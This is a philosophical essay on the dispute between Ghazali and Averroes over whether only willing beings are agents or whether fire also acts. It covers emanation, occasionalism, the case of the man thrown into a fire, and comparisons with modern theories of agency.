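# What makes something an agent: Ghazali, Averroes and the dispute over will, compulsion and responsibility

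## The dispute, its authors and its background

Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (c. 1056–1111), a theologian and jurist from north-eastern Iran, and Ibn Rushd (1126–1198), a jurist, physician and philosopher from Córdoba whom Latin readers called Averroes, disagreed about what makes something an agent. Both used "agent" (in Arabic *fāʿil*, a doer) to mean that from which an act proceeds. Ghazali held that only a being that knows and wills can be an agent. Averroes held that fire is an agent in the full sense when it heats something, although it has no knowledge or desires. Ghazali attacked the philosophers of his time in *Incoherence of the Philosophers* (English translation 1963). Averroes, born fifteen years after Ghazali's death, answered him in *Tahafut al-Tahafut* ("The Incoherence of the Incoherence").

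The dispute began over whether God acted in making the world. The philosophers said that he did, but they also held, as Ghazali understood them, that the world follows from God by necessity, as light follows from the sun or a shadow from a person. Ghazali thought that if this were so, God had not done anything. The sun cannot withhold its light, and someone who says that a lamp "does" the light is stretching the word. A lamp and an agent are both causes, he argued, but an agent causes "in a special manner", through will and free choice. In his view, the philosophers still called God an agent, a word that Muslims honour, but no longer used the word with its proper meaning.

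That argument needs a premise about agents in general. Nobody can observe God making a world, so the discussion moved to things people can observe. Ghazali pointed out that hardly anyone objects to the statement that a wall or a stone does not act. The philosophers did object, because they counted falling as an act of the stone and heating as an act of the fire. If they were right about fire, a cause without a will can be an agent, and the comparison with the sun does not by itself show that God is not one. If they were wrong, their God is an agent only figuratively. Human beings entered the discussion because they are the one familiar case of a cause that wills its effects, and because a person and a fire can both contribute to the same event. Averroes distrusted the inference from everyday agents to God and said it needed its own proof, but he still defended the claim that fire acts.

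### Philosophers and theologians

"The philosophers" in both books are the Arabic-writing followers of Aristotle. Translators, many of them Syrian Christians, put Greek philosophy and science into Arabic from the eighth century to the early tenth, and the movement that grew up around these translations was called *falsafa*, from the Greek *philosophia*. Its members called Aristotle the First Teacher but read him through the Neoplatonists of late antiquity, who derived everything in the world from a single first principle. This was partly understandable, because one of the texts in circulation, the *Theology of Aristotle*, was adapted from the work of the Neoplatonist Plotinus but presented as Aristotle's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Metaphysics* explains.

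The most important of these philosophers for this dispute are al-Farabi (870–950), known as the "Second Teacher", and Avicenna (Ibn Sina, c. 980–1037). Al-Farabi taught that the world has no beginning and that prophets express in symbols what philosophers know by argument. Avicenna developed the system much further. His encyclopedia *The Healing* largely displaced Aristotle's own writings among Arabic readers, so Ghazali's arguments against Aristotle are usually aimed at Avicenna.

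The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought* traces the theologians' own dispute about agents to two attributes of God, justice and power. The Muʿtazilites, a school active from the eighth century, argued from divine justice that people must produce their own acts, since God would be unjust to reward and punish them for acts they did not produce. Al-Ashʿari (874–936), who started from divine power, replied that the Muʿtazilites had limited it. His followers, the Ashʿarites, held that God controls the production of everything, including human acts. They used the term "acquisition" for the relation that a person still has to an act that God creates.

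Ghazali belonged to this second school. He studied with the Ashʿarite theologian al-Juwayni (1028–1085) in Nishapur, and in 1091 the vizier Nizam al-Mulk appointed him to a leading college in Baghdad. He published the *Incoherence* around 1095. In the same year he gave up his posts and left the city, having concluded that a virtuous religious life did not go together with service to sultans and viziers. (Later historians put his birth in 1058 or 1059; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali* prefers 1055 or 1056, on the evidence of remarks in his letters and autobiography.)

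Averroes wrote for at least four decades, on law, medicine and every branch of philosophy, and became the most scrupulous of Aristotle's medieval commentators. Late in life he lost favour with the Almohads, the dynasty then ruling Muslim Spain, who exiled him to Lucena, a town south-east of Córdoba. The reasons remain unclear, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ibn Rushd. He died in Marrakesh in 1198. After that, his most attentive readers were Jews and Christians.

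### The two books

*The Incoherence of the Philosophers* takes up twenty teachings, sixteen from metaphysics and four from natural science. Ghazali states each teaching, lets the philosophers defend it under the words "If it is said", and replies under "we will answer", often through several rounds. The philosophers claimed to have demonstrations, or proofs from premises nobody can reasonably deny. Ghazali's main aim was to show that they had none for these twenty. At the end he rules that anyone who publicly teaches any of three of them is an unbeliever who may lawfully be put to death: that the world has no beginning, that God knows kinds of things but not individuals, and that souls never return to bodies. The problem about agency, the third of the twenty, is not on that list, though part of it depends on the world having no beginning.

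In his second preface, Ghazali sets aside disagreements that are only about words, such as whether to call God a "substance", once both sides agree on what they mean. The philosophers he imagines in the third problem ask him to treat the word "agent" the same way. They explain that they mean the cause on which the world's existence depends, and that there is no point in quarrelling over the word if someone dislikes it. Ghazali refuses because he thinks the word has a real meaning, which includes will, and that a Muslim who calls God the maker of the world is committed to that meaning.

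Averroes's reply is a running commentary. He copies out a passage after "Ghazali says", comments after "I say", and goes on to the next, so his readers get most of Ghazali's book along with the answer. The philosophers also speak in it, but in the words Ghazali gave them, and Averroes complains more than once that those words are wrong. When Ghazali has the philosophers concede that by God's agency they mean only that God is a cause, Averroes compares him to a guardian extracting a confession from his ward. Averroes says at the start that he aims to sort the book's assertions by how much conviction they deserve and to prove that most of them fall short of truth. He is less measured elsewhere, and suggests at one point that a better title for Ghazali's work would be "The Incoherence of Ghazali".

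### Causes, potency and necessity

Aristotle taught that to know a thing is to know why it is so, and he sorted the answers into four kinds of cause. Al-Kindi (800–870), an earlier Arabic philosopher, illustrated one of them with the making of a gold coin, which can illustrate the other three as well. The gold is the material cause, and the form of a coin is the formal cause. The craftsman who joins the two is the efficient cause, and what the coin is for is the final cause. Arabic authors commonly called the efficient cause *fāʿil*, which also means a doer. A philosopher who wrote that fire is the *fāʿil* of heat was using a standard technical term, but a theologian reading him could fairly object that fire does not do anything. Some of the dispute comes from this double use, but it is not only about words, because Averroes did not think the technical sense was borrowed or figurative.

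Aristotle's account of change adds the terms potency, which is what a thing can become, and actuality, which is what it now is. Cold water is hot in potency, and over a fire it becomes hot in actuality. The potency has to be there already, since fire, as Averroes says, cannot turn something into fire unless that thing is ready to receive it. Averroes defines an agent as what brings something else from potency to actuality.

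For natural science, Avicenna accepted the definition of an agent as a source of motion in something else. For metaphysics he wanted a wider definition, in which an agent is whatever gives existence to another thing. This lets God count as the agent of the whole world, with no earlier material to work on. It also lets Avicenna drop a feature of ordinary agents that many people consider essential, that they are idle before they act.

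He combined this with a claim about necessity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs from *The Healing*. Considered by itself, an event that has a cause might or might not happen. If something is added that merely could bring the event about, it still might or might not happen, so the addition does not explain why it happened. Only something that guarantees the event can explain it, so a cause in the full sense makes its effect necessary. With ordinary things, the full cause includes many conditions; fire burns cotton only if it touches the cotton and the cotton is dry. God needs no such conditions, and because God does not change, neither do God's knowledge and will. Therefore, whenever God exists, God's immediate effect exists too.

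That effect is a single immaterial intellect, because Avicenna held that only one thing can come from something wholly simple. The variety of the world arises at later stages. In Ghazali's summary of the theory, the first intellect knows its source, knows itself, and might not have existed. These three aspects give rise to a second intellect, the soul of the outermost heavenly sphere, and the body of that sphere. The pattern repeats through nine spheres and ten intellects down to the world below the moon. Philosophers call this emanation. Ghazali commented that if a man said he had dreamed such things, people would think he was ill.

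Readers of Avicenna still disagree about whether his God acts freely. On the usual reading, God cannot fail to produce the first intellect, and Swanstrom notes that Thomas Aquinas (d. 1274), who understood Avicenna this way, argued against him at length. Other readers think the necessity is less damaging than it looks. Legenhausen (2009), in *Necessity, Causation, And Determinism In Ibn Sina And His Critics*, classes Avicenna as a compatibilist, someone who thinks that freedom can coexist with determining causes. Avicenna does speak of God's will and makes it one of the principles by which God acts. Ghazali states flatly that the philosophers' God has no will, but he is drawing that conclusion from their system, and they would not have put it that way.

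### A world in which only God causes

The Ashʿarites had a very different picture of how things happen. Most Muslim theologians of the period thought that the world consists of atoms and their properties, and that God makes it again at every moment it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pale skin reddening in sunlight: God stops recreating the paleness and creates redness in its place. The Muʿtazilites made an exception for human acts. Take the exception away, as the Ashʿarites did, and the result is roughly occasionalism, the doctrine that God alone causes events and that created things have no effect of their own. (Some scholars think that al-Ashʿari himself stopped short of it, because he did speak of powers that God creates in people.)

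Ghazali gave the doctrine its best-known defence in the seventeenth problem of the *Incoherence*. He sees no contradiction in fire touching cotton without burning it, or in cotton burning without touching fire. He holds that contact and burning go together because God creates them side by side. He relies on the same idea in the problem about agency, where he says that if a man moves his hand in a basin of water, the movement of the water is an act of God and not of the man.

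This seems to conflict with his definition of an agent. Human beings have knowledge and will, so they should qualify under that definition, and Ghazali assumes they do in his everyday examples. But if God alone causes events, it is hard to see what a person adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Ghazali accepted that people are agents in the sense he had defined.

### Ghazali's three reasons

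The third problem gives three reasons why, on the philosophers' own principles, the world cannot be God's act.

- An agent must will the act, choose freely, and know what it wills. The philosophers' God has no will, and indeed no attributes at all; whatever comes from God comes by necessity.
- An act must have a beginning in time. The philosophers say that the world has always existed.
- Only one thing can come from what is one. Their God is one in every respect, and the world is made up of many different things.

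The last of these concerns emanation. The philosophers reply that plurality enters through the chain of intellects. Ghazali answers that a body consists of matter and form, neither of which produced the other, so somewhere in the chain a single cause must have had more than one effect. Averroes grants that this is a real difficulty for anyone who accepts the principle. He blames Farabi and Avicenna for it, because they conceded that God acts like a simple cause in the observable world, which has only one effect. The outcome of this argument doesn't affect any question about will, nature or responsibility, so the dispute over agents needs only the other two.

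### What each author was defending

Ghazali says in his third preface that he approaches the philosophers "to attack, not to defend something of mine own", and that he will borrow arguments from rival theological schools. His book is therefore not a statement of Ashʿarite doctrine, and Averroes's reply is not a statement of Avicenna's. Ghazali even attacks some teachings that he accepted himself, since he only needed to show that the philosophers had not proved them. An argument in the *Incoherence* is therefore weak evidence of what he believed. Averroes even wondered whether the people of his time had obliged Ghazali to write the book, to clear himself of the suspicion that he agreed with the philosophers. The definition of an agent is better evidence of Ghazali's views than most of the book, because he argues along similar lines in his treatise *On Power*, where he sets out his own doctrine.

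Averroes was defending Aristotle, and he often thought that Avicenna had got Aristotle wrong. He judges that the first proof in the book, an argument for the eternity of the world that Ghazali puts forward on the philosophers' behalf, falls short of demonstration. In the discussion of agency, he calls one of Avicenna's arguments sophistical and answers Ghazali's objection to it with "All this is true." His own views also changed. He accepted emanation in his early writings and rejected it in his mature ones. In the reply to Ghazali, he says that God draws the universe from non-existence into existence. By the time of his long commentary on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, he held that God is the final cause of the world's motion and strictly speaking not a creator.

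## Two definitions of an agent

Ghazali holds that an agent must have will, free choice and knowledge of what it wills. Averroes requires only that it take something else from potency to actuality, which happens "sometimes from deliberation and choice, sometimes by nature". He treats agents as a genus with two species, natural and voluntary, distinguished by whether they have a will.

The definitions agree about many cases. Both count someone who lights a stove on purpose as an agent and exclude numbers. They disagree about causes that change other things without knowing it, such as fire, medicines and the organs that digest food. Ghazali gives several arguments for leaving these out, and Averroes answers them one at a time.

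### The lamp and the shadow

Ghazali argues that an agent causes things through will and choice, and that the philosophers' God produces the world without either. He concludes that the philosophers can call God an agent only by metaphor, as when people say that a lamp makes light or that a man makes his shadow.

The first premise restates Ghazali's definition, so someone who rejects the definition has no reason to accept the argument. The premise's only support comes from the examples, because it does sound odd to say that a man "does" his shadow. Averroes agrees, saying that the philosophers, too, call a man the agent of his shadow only by metaphor. But his reason is that a shadow is inseparable from the man who casts it, while everyone agrees that an agent is separable from the thing it acts on. If that explanation is right, the shadow is no evidence that agents need a will.

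Averroes does not explain here what he means by "separable". He might mean that the effect can outlast the agent. Fire would pass that test, since cotton keeps burning after someone takes away the flame that lit it. But God would fail it, because Averroes says that God both produces and conserves the world. The philosophers in Ghazali's book make the same point by contrasting God with a builder, whose building still stands after he dies.

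A later remark by Averroes suggests a better reading. Ghazali has the philosophers say that by "agent" they mean only the cause without which the world would not exist. Averroes rejects this answer because someone could infer from it that God is the form of the universe, in the way that the soul is a principle of the body, and he says no philosopher believes that. A thing cannot exist without its form, but its form is part of what it is, whereas an agent has to be something other than the thing it acts on. On this reading, separability distinguishes agents from two of Aristotle's other causes, form and matter.

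This also explains why Averroes can agree with Ghazali that not every cause is an agent. Ghazali had attributed to the philosophers the principle that whatever exists through another thing has that thing as its agent. Averroes thinks this is too broad. A bronze statue, for example, exists through its bronze, but the bronze did not make it. He counts a cause as an agent only if it brings potency into actuality.

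Averroes's reply mentions only the shadow, but the lamp is a harder case. The air in a dark room is lit in potency, and a lamp makes it lit in actuality, so the lamp seems to satisfy his definition. The lamp is also a different thing from the air. Yet the light disappears when the lamp does, just as the shadow disappears when the man does. Averroes could still distinguish the two cases by pointing out that a shadow is only a place that light does not reach, so the man has not made anything actual. But that argument would exclude the shadow without needing separability.

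### What people say about lifeless things

Ghazali also appeals to the common saying that lifeless things do not act. He argues that if every cause were an agent, the saying would be false, but nearly everyone accepts it, so not every cause is an agent. Averroes has already granted this. Ghazali needs the stronger conclusion that no lifeless cause is an agent, which follows only if the saying means exactly what he takes it to mean.

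Averroes thinks that people who deny that a stone acts mean only that it does not act rationally and voluntarily, and that they have not considered whether it acts in any other way. He gives two examples of things that act without a will. Fire turns whatever is warm and dry into more fire. The bodies of animals contain powers that turn food into part of the animal and direct its body generally. Averroes cites the Greek physician Galen in saying that the animal would die if these powers stopped.

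The example of food is the better of the two because it concerns a living thing. Ghazali tends to treat "lifeless" and "without a will" as the same category, and says that only animals have acts. But an animal digests food without deciding to, and need not know that it is doing so. If digestion is an act, then acts do not require will, even in animals. If it is not, then being alive is not what makes something an act, and the saying about stones and walls supports Ghazali less than it seemed to.

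The saying may also have come more naturally to theologians than to most people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Muʿtazilites counted God and human beings as agents. They held that a man who strikes another into a coma produces the blow directly and the coma by "generation", since he produced its cause. They did not need to count the fist or the injury as another agent. Someone with that training would find it obvious that stones do nothing, but a physician who prescribed purgatives might not.

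The philosophers in Ghazali's book reply with common sayings of their own. Arabic speakers say that fire burns, a sword cuts, ice cools, bread satisfies hunger, water quenches thirst, and scammony (a bindweed that doctors used as a laxative) loosens the bowels. They argue that "he strikes" means that he performs the act of striking, so "it burns" should mean that the fire performs the act of burning. They say it is arbitrary to assume that all of this is metaphor. Ghazali answers that it is all metaphor. As proof, he says that when one man throws another into a fire and the victim dies, people call the man who threw him the killer, not the fire.

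Averroes agrees that Arabic speakers use the word "agent" literally for anything that affects something else, willing or not, but he calls the argument from these examples "dialectical and of no importance". In Aristotle's logic, a dialectical argument starts from generally accepted opinions, which can be false. Even if every Arabic speaker said that fire acts, that would not prove that it does. Averroes bases his own case on the definition of an agent, which he takes from the theory of the four causes.

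The same standard counts against Ghazali, whose saying about lifeless things is also a report of what people accept. It also counts against Averroes, who supported separability by "common consent" and will soon claim that no intelligent person disagrees with him about the division of acts. The philosophers' example of the sword does not suit Averroes, because he holds that people attribute an act to whoever set the instrument in motion. A sword cuts only when someone swings it, so by his principle the agent is the swordsman rather than the sword.

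### "Natural act" and "voluntary act"

The philosophers in Ghazali's book have a more careful argument about language. They say that some acts happen by nature and some by choice, just as some use an instrument and some do not. If will were part of the meaning of "act", "natural act" would be a contradiction and "voluntary act" would be redundant, like "animal man". Neither phrase sounds wrong, so they conclude that will is not part of the meaning.

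Ghazali accepts the conditional but says both phrases are faulty. In his view, "natural act" is a contradiction, which people fail to notice because they are used to calling any cause an agent by metaphor, and the phrase makes sense on that reading. "Voluntary act" is redundant, but he thinks people add "voluntary" to rule out the metaphor and show that they mean "act" in the real sense. They say "he saw with his eye" and "he spoke with his tongue" for the same reason. Nobody literally sees or speaks with anything else, but people also talk of seeing with the heart and of saying yes with a nod.

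This ingenious reply weakens the philosophers' argument by showing that a phrase can sound informative even when the added word only gives emphasis. But it does not establish that "voluntary" is such a word.

Averroes tries to show that it is not. Nobody says "he saw with his eye, and he saw without his eye" to divide seeing into two kinds. But people divide acts into natural and voluntary ones, and he claims that no intelligent person disputes the division. This begs the question, since Ghazali disputes it. Ghazali can say that people are dividing causes, or events, and that only one of the two groups contains acts. Averroes is right that the two phrases work differently, but this does not settle which of them describes a genuine act.

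Averroes then turns the argument around. Only natural agents act constantly, he says. Fire always heats what it can heat, but a person may write today and refuse tomorrow. If only one of the two can be a real agent, an opponent of the theologians could say that fire literally acts, just as the eye literally sees, and that people act only metaphorically. He adds that Ashʿarites are in a weak position to object, because they deny that human beings have any effect on the world.

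Averroes presents this as something an opponent "might" say, and it cannot be his own view, because he holds that both kinds of agent are literally agents. Still, it shows that Ghazali has assumed which use of the word is literal and which is metaphorical. Metaphors usually extend a word from the clearest case to less clear ones, and Ghazali takes the deliberate human act to be the clearest case without arguing for it. But constancy is a poor alternative test of which case is clearest. A man standing in the sun casts a shadow more reliably than fire burns anything, since fire needs suitable fuel, and Averroes agrees that casting a shadow is not an act.

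### The comparison with will

Ghazali's last argument about words is an analogy. Willing something includes knowing what it is, so it would be a mistake to divide willing into a kind with this knowledge and a kind without it. Ghazali says that dividing acts into voluntary and natural ones is the same mistake, because acting includes willing.

Averroes agrees with Ghazali that willing requires knowledge, so he reads the Qur'an's description of a wall that "wanted" to fall down as a metaphor. Ghazali says the same about a stone that "seeks" the centre of the earth. But Averroes denies that acting requires will in the way that willing requires knowledge. He argues that one thing can make another actual without knowing anything about it, so the definition of an act does not include knowledge, and therefore does not include will.

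Ghazali and Averroes agree about what wanting is, and about walls and stones that seem to want things. They disagree only about whether every act includes a will, which is the premise the analogy was supposed to support.

### Whether an act must begin

Ghazali's second objection to the philosophers is that an act must have a beginning, since he takes acting to mean bringing something from non-existence into existence.

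The philosophers in Ghazali's book ask what comes from the agent when something begins to exist. They answer that only the existence does, because nobody can produce or influence the earlier non-existence. They conclude that an agent whose effect exists forever is still its agent, and is all the more effective for it. Ghazali replies that the earlier non-existence can be a condition of an act without being something the agent produces. Every act has such conditions. A person cannot act without existing and having knowledge, power and will, none of which he produced.

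The philosophers next compare God to a hand moving in a basin of water. The hand moves the water, though both move at the same time. If the hand had been moving forever, the water would have been moving forever too, and its movement would still be an effect. Ghazali agrees that an act can be simultaneous with its agent, but objects that an eternal effect is still not an act. He adds that a finger moving in water does not act anyway, because the act belongs to the person whose finger it is. But he concedes that if that person were eternal and had always been moving his finger, the movement would still be his act, because each part of it would be new.

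Averroes describes the eternity of the world in much the same way. He agrees that the world would have no agent if it were complete and eternal by itself. But he thinks God is always producing it, and that someone who produces without end has a better claim to be called a producer than someone who produces for a while and stops. Ghazali's eternal finger-mover also produces something new at every moment without ever having begun. Ghazali would still object that, on the philosophers' view, the heavens themselves, unlike their movements, are not new at any moment. The definition of an act does not settle this dispute, which is about whether the world resembles a movement.

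### Whether the dispute is only about words

Ghazali twice refuses the philosophers' offer to stop quarrelling over the word "agent". He thinks they keep the word to win favour with Muslims. He says that uttering words that have lost their meaning does not fulfil religious obligations, and that the philosophers should say openly that God does not act.

This is consistent with Ghazali's willingness to let the philosophers call God a "substance", where the only question left is whether religious law permits the name. But he thinks they have kept the word "agent" while changing its meaning.

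Averroes refuses the offer too. He says Ghazali's conclusion would be correct if the philosophers held the view Ghazali attributes to them, since the world would then have no agent of any kind. He also objects to the charge of dishonesty. He says an impostor tries to confuse people, and someone who makes a mistake while looking for the truth is not an impostor.

One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed word and see what disagreement remains. If Ghazali and Averroes gave up the word "agent", they would still disagree about whether the philosophers believe in a God who wills. Averroes says they do, but that God's will is unlike human will. He thinks this is no harder to accept than saying that God's knowledge is unlike human knowledge. Ghazali could fairly ask whether Averroes is now doing to "will" what the philosophers did to "agent", keeping the word but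 giving up most of its meaning.

The test gives a different result for fire. In this part of the book, Ghazali speaks of fire as the nearest cause of a burned man's death, and Averroes agrees that fire has no knowledge or will. Neither makes a claim about how fire behaves that the other has to deny. If the argument had ended there, one could reasonably say that they differ only about how widely to apply the word "agent". But if God alone causes events, as Ghazali argues in the seventeenth problem, fire makes nothing actual, so it is not an agent even on Averroes's definition. Averroes notices this and says that he will deal later with the theologians' denial that fire is an agent.

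Ghazali and Averroes also start from different contrasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action explains that the question "What makes something an action?" changes with what one is trying to distinguish actions from. In a familiar modern version, Wittgenstein asks what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. Ghazali similarly asks how a deed differs from something that merely results from a cause, while Averroes asks how an agent differs from matter, form and purpose. Each definition is a sensible answer to its author's question. They conflict because both authors apply their definitions to the same claim, that God is the agent of the world.

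### Kindi's true agent

The ninth-century philosopher al-Kindi had already distinguished real agents from metaphorical ones, but he drew the line in a different place. In a short treatise, he says that acting in the true sense is bringing things into being from nothing, which only God does. A true agent acts on other things without being acted on itself. God acts directly on the first created thing, which acts on the next, and so on down, so every created thing is acted on before it has any effect of its own. Al-Kindi concludes that created things are really recipients of action, and that people call them agents by metaphor.

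Human beings are therefore in the same position as fire. A person has knowledge and will, but something else made him and continues to affect him, so on this view he is not truly an agent either. Ghazali's definition does count him as an agent. If God alone causes events, the result looks closer to Kindi's view, although Kindi holds that created things pass effects along and occasionalists deny this.

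Averroes can accept most of Kindi's picture without saying that things other than God are agents only metaphorically. He calls God the agent of all the other agents and thinks God's action is more perfect than theirs. But his definition doesn't require an agent to be free from outside influence, so fire can depend on God for its power to burn and still be the agent that turns the wood into fire.

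### Lifeless agents in recent philosophy

Philosophers still disagree about whether lifeless things act. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, describe an agent as something or someone that makes things happen. Oxygen rusts iron, beavers build dams, and people speak of cleaning agents and painkilling agents. On their account, to act is to exercise a causal power, which means causing an event. Human beings, unlike oxygen, have a special kind of agency because they can choose to exercise such a power, and choose for a reason.

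Alvarez and Hyman also say that an agent causes the *result* of its act, rather than the act itself. If an agent caused its acts, and causing an act were itself an act, the agent would have to cause that act as well, and so on forever. When a man raises his arm, his act is the raising, and its result is that the arm goes up. When the sun melts a piece of chocolate, its act is the melting of the chocolate, and the result is that the chocolate melts. A stained tablecloth may be a further consequence.

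Some of their opponents exclude lifeless things for a reason similar to Kindi's. Richard Taylor, an American philosopher writing in the 1960s, held that agents move themselves and that lifeless matter is only ever acted on. Unlike Kindi, he counted people and animals as agents along with God. Alvarez and Hyman reply that whether something is active or passive depends on the event. A boxer is active when he lands a punch and passive when he takes one. The claim that lifeless things are purely passive is also less plausible for acid, radium or a volcano than for sticks and stones. They say that nothing, "except perhaps God", is purely active or purely passive, so people would not count as agents either if agents had to be purely active.

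Taylor also argued that acid is not an agent, because it never makes sense to say that it is "up to" the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Ghazali said much the same about the philosophers' God, who could not have avoided producing the world. Alvarez and Hyman reply that the acid is still an agent, because it has the power to dissolve zinc and uses it, even though it cannot choose whether to do so. If a man drops the zinc into the acid, he and the acid are agents of different kinds, and each causes a different event. Alvarez and Hyman do not attribute purposes to the acid, since they hold that purposes belong only to the special kind of agency.

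This is close to Averroes's position, but it refers to a power to cause events instead of potency and actuality. It does not support everything that Ghazali attributes to the philosophers. He says they count falling among a stone's acts, whereas Alvarez and Hyman say that falling is something that happens to whatever falls, even a person. On their view, a stone would be an agent if it broke a window, but not if it merely dropped. The case of the man and his shadow remains difficult, because whether he is the agent depends on whether keeping light off a wall counts as causing something. Alvarez and Hyman accept that any vagueness in "cause" carries over into "agency".

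Many philosophers would say that this makes agency too common to be interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that agents in the broad sense are virtually everywhere, but that philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly, for the performance of intentional actions. It associates the narrower use mainly with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who thought that what makes something an action has to be explained in terms of intention.

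Davidson's version does not require an agent to intend everything he does. Suppose a woman pulls a lever and unintentionally opens a trap. Davidson counts one action, which is intentional under the description "pulling the lever", so opening the trap is her action too. Acid does nothing that is intentional under any description, so on this view it is not an agent. Alvarez and Hyman instead count two actions by the woman, because the lever's moving and the trap's opening are two events. They also think that some human actions are not intentional under any description.

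The narrower use gives Ghazali only limited support. He claimed that people who say things like "acid dissolves zinc" are speaking figuratively, but a philosopher who studies intentional action can agree that acid literally dissolves zinc and say only that this is not the subject. *Action and Agent (1965)* puts forward a view nearer to Ghazali's, that material objects "do not do anything" and that what happens to them consists of events, never actions. Anyone who holds that view still has to explain why it is figurative to say that acid dissolves zinc, given that the acid is the reason the zinc is gone.

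## The man thrown into the fire

Ghazali supported his claim that fire "burns" things only in a metaphorical sense with the example of a man who throws another into a fire and kills him. His examples of lamps and stones involved no person who could be called the agent instead. Here a man and a fire both contribute to the death, so one can ask which of them people treat as its agent, and why.

### The argument

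Ghazali argues roughly as follows.

1. Some events depend on two factors, one voluntary and one involuntary.
2. The victim's death is an event of this kind. It depends on the throw, which is voluntary, and on the effect of the fire, which is not.
3. Reason, language and custom all attribute the killing to the man. People call the fire a killer only by metaphor.
4. The fire was nevertheless the nearer cause of the death. The man only brought the victim and the fire together.
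5. If "agent" applied in the same sense to causes with a will and causes without one, reason, language and custom would not all choose the man.
6. Therefore, in its proper sense, "agent" names only a cause that wills.

He adds that nobody would object if someone said that this man, and no one else, was the killer.

Premise 4 rules out the explanation that people name whichever cause is closest to the effect, because they would then name the fire. Ghazali infers that they are looking for a will. But premise 5 is true only if nothing else explains their choice, and he does not look for other explanations.

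Premise 3 is also less secure than he thinks. Al-Kindi gave the example of an archer who kills an animal, calling the archer the remote cause of the killing and the arrow the proximate cause. He writes that "the arrow produces the killing of the living thing by wounding it" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Al-Kindi was illustrating how God, as a remote cause, works through created things, and he wasn't trying to excuse the archer. Still, he was a careful writer, and he was willing to say that the nearer cause did the killing.

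Ghazali did not believe premise 4, since he held that God creates the burning. López Farjeat (2009), in *La crítica de Averroes contra el determinismo de al-Ghazali y los asharíes*, quotes a list from the seventeenth problem in which Ghazali denies that death follows even from beheading. If fire contributes nothing to the death, people are right not to call it the killer, but its lack of a will is irrelevant. Ghazali can still use the premise against the philosophers, because they accept it.

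### Averroes's reply

Averroes calls this "an answer of the wicked who heap fallacy on fallacy", though he adds that Ghazali himself is above such things. He agrees that the man is the killer, but he explains this by saying that people attribute an act only to its first mover, never to its instrument. The man who kills with fire is the agent in the proper sense, and the fire is his instrument. On this account, people would choose the man over the fire even if both kinds of cause could be agents, which gives premise 5 the competing explanation it lacked.

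Averroes then removes the thrower from the example. If a fire burns someone and this did not depend on anybody's choice, he says, nobody would claim that the fire burned him metaphorically. This is an appeal to common usage, which Averroes had just dismissed as unimportant. But he is answering an argument from usage, so he only needs to show that usage contradicts it.

Finally, Averroes names the mistake he thinks Ghazali has made, which is to take a statement that is true with a qualification and assert it without the qualification. Logicians call this *a dicto secundum quid ad dictum simpliciter*. Averroes's example is a black man who has white teeth. The man is white with respect to his teeth, but it does not follow that he is white.

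Averroes does not say which of Ghazali's statements he has in mind. The obvious candidate is the step from "fire is not the agent when a man kills with it" to "fire is not an agent". But in his next sentence Averroes returns to God and repeats that the philosophers deny only that God wills in the way that people do. He may therefore be objecting that Ghazali has turned "God does not will as we do" into "God does not will". The two objections are compatible.

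Calling the fire an instrument is slightly odd. An archer sets his arrow in motion, but the man in Ghazali's example moves only the victim, and the fire was already burning. In Avicenna's terms, the man only supplied contact, one of the conditions fire needs to burn something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Avicenna said that a builder truly causes the building work but is only an "auxiliary" cause of the house's existence. By the same reasoning, the man would truly cause the throw but be only an auxiliary cause of the death.

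Averroes must therefore mean by "instrument" something a person uses for a purpose, whether or not he sets it moving. This is a reasonable use of the word, since a doctor can use a laxative to treat a patient without moving it through the patient's bowels himself. But on this reading the fire can be both the instrument of the killing and, by its own nature, the agent of the burning.

### Four variants

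Ghazali thinks people call the thrower the killer because he has a will, while Averroes thinks they do so because he is the first mover. In the original example the thrower has a will and is also the first mover, so the example cannot show which explanation is right.

Suppose that lightning starts a fire, which kills a man in his sleep. On Averroes's definition, the fire is an agent in the full sense. On Ghazali's, there is no agent here unless it is God, because neither the fire nor the lightning has a will. Most people would readily say that the fire killed the man, which favours Averroes. Ghazali can answer that this is a metaphor people have stopped noticing, as he said about "natural act". But the example of the man thrown into the fire doesn't support this answer, because it shows only what people say when there is a person to name as the killer.

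Suppose one man shoves another, who stumbles into a third and knocks him into the fire. Ghazali and Averroes would both call the first man the agent. The second man willed nothing, and his body passed on a movement that began with someone else, much as an arrow does. (If the first man had threatened him instead of shoving him, he would have had a choice, and the example would be about duress.) If a gust of wind had shoved the second man, Averroes's definition would let him call the wind an agent, while under Ghazali's there would be no agent, again leaving God aside.

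Ghazali and Averroes also differ if the man who shoved never saw the third man. He willed the shove but neither willed nor foresaw the death. Ghazali says that an agent must know what he wills, so on a strict reading the death is not this man's act, although his shove led to it. Averroes says that one thing can make another actual without knowing it, so he can count the man as an agent of the death while denying that he killed voluntarily.

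A released animal is a harder case for both Ghazali and Averroes. Suppose a man opens a leopard's cage, and the leopard kills his neighbour. Ghazali says that only animals can will or seek anything, so the leopard might count as an agent. If it has the kind of choice he requires, the death has two voluntary causes, and his rule of attributing an event to its voluntary cause does not decide between them. The man is the only agent if the leopard lacks that kind of choice.

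For Averroes, the leopard is unlike an arrow because it moves itself. Opening the cage only removes an obstacle. If the man opened it to have his neighbour killed, he used the leopard as he might have used a fire, and Averroes can call him the killer. If he was merely careless, he was not using the leopard to do anything, and the first mover seems to be the leopard. Many people would still hold the man responsible, so in this case, unlike that of the fire, the first mover and the person to blame may be different.

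Finally, suppose that two men push the victim into the fire together, and neither could have done it alone. Both definitions make both men agents. Neither man is the only killer, and there is no single first mover, because the two pushes act in parallel.

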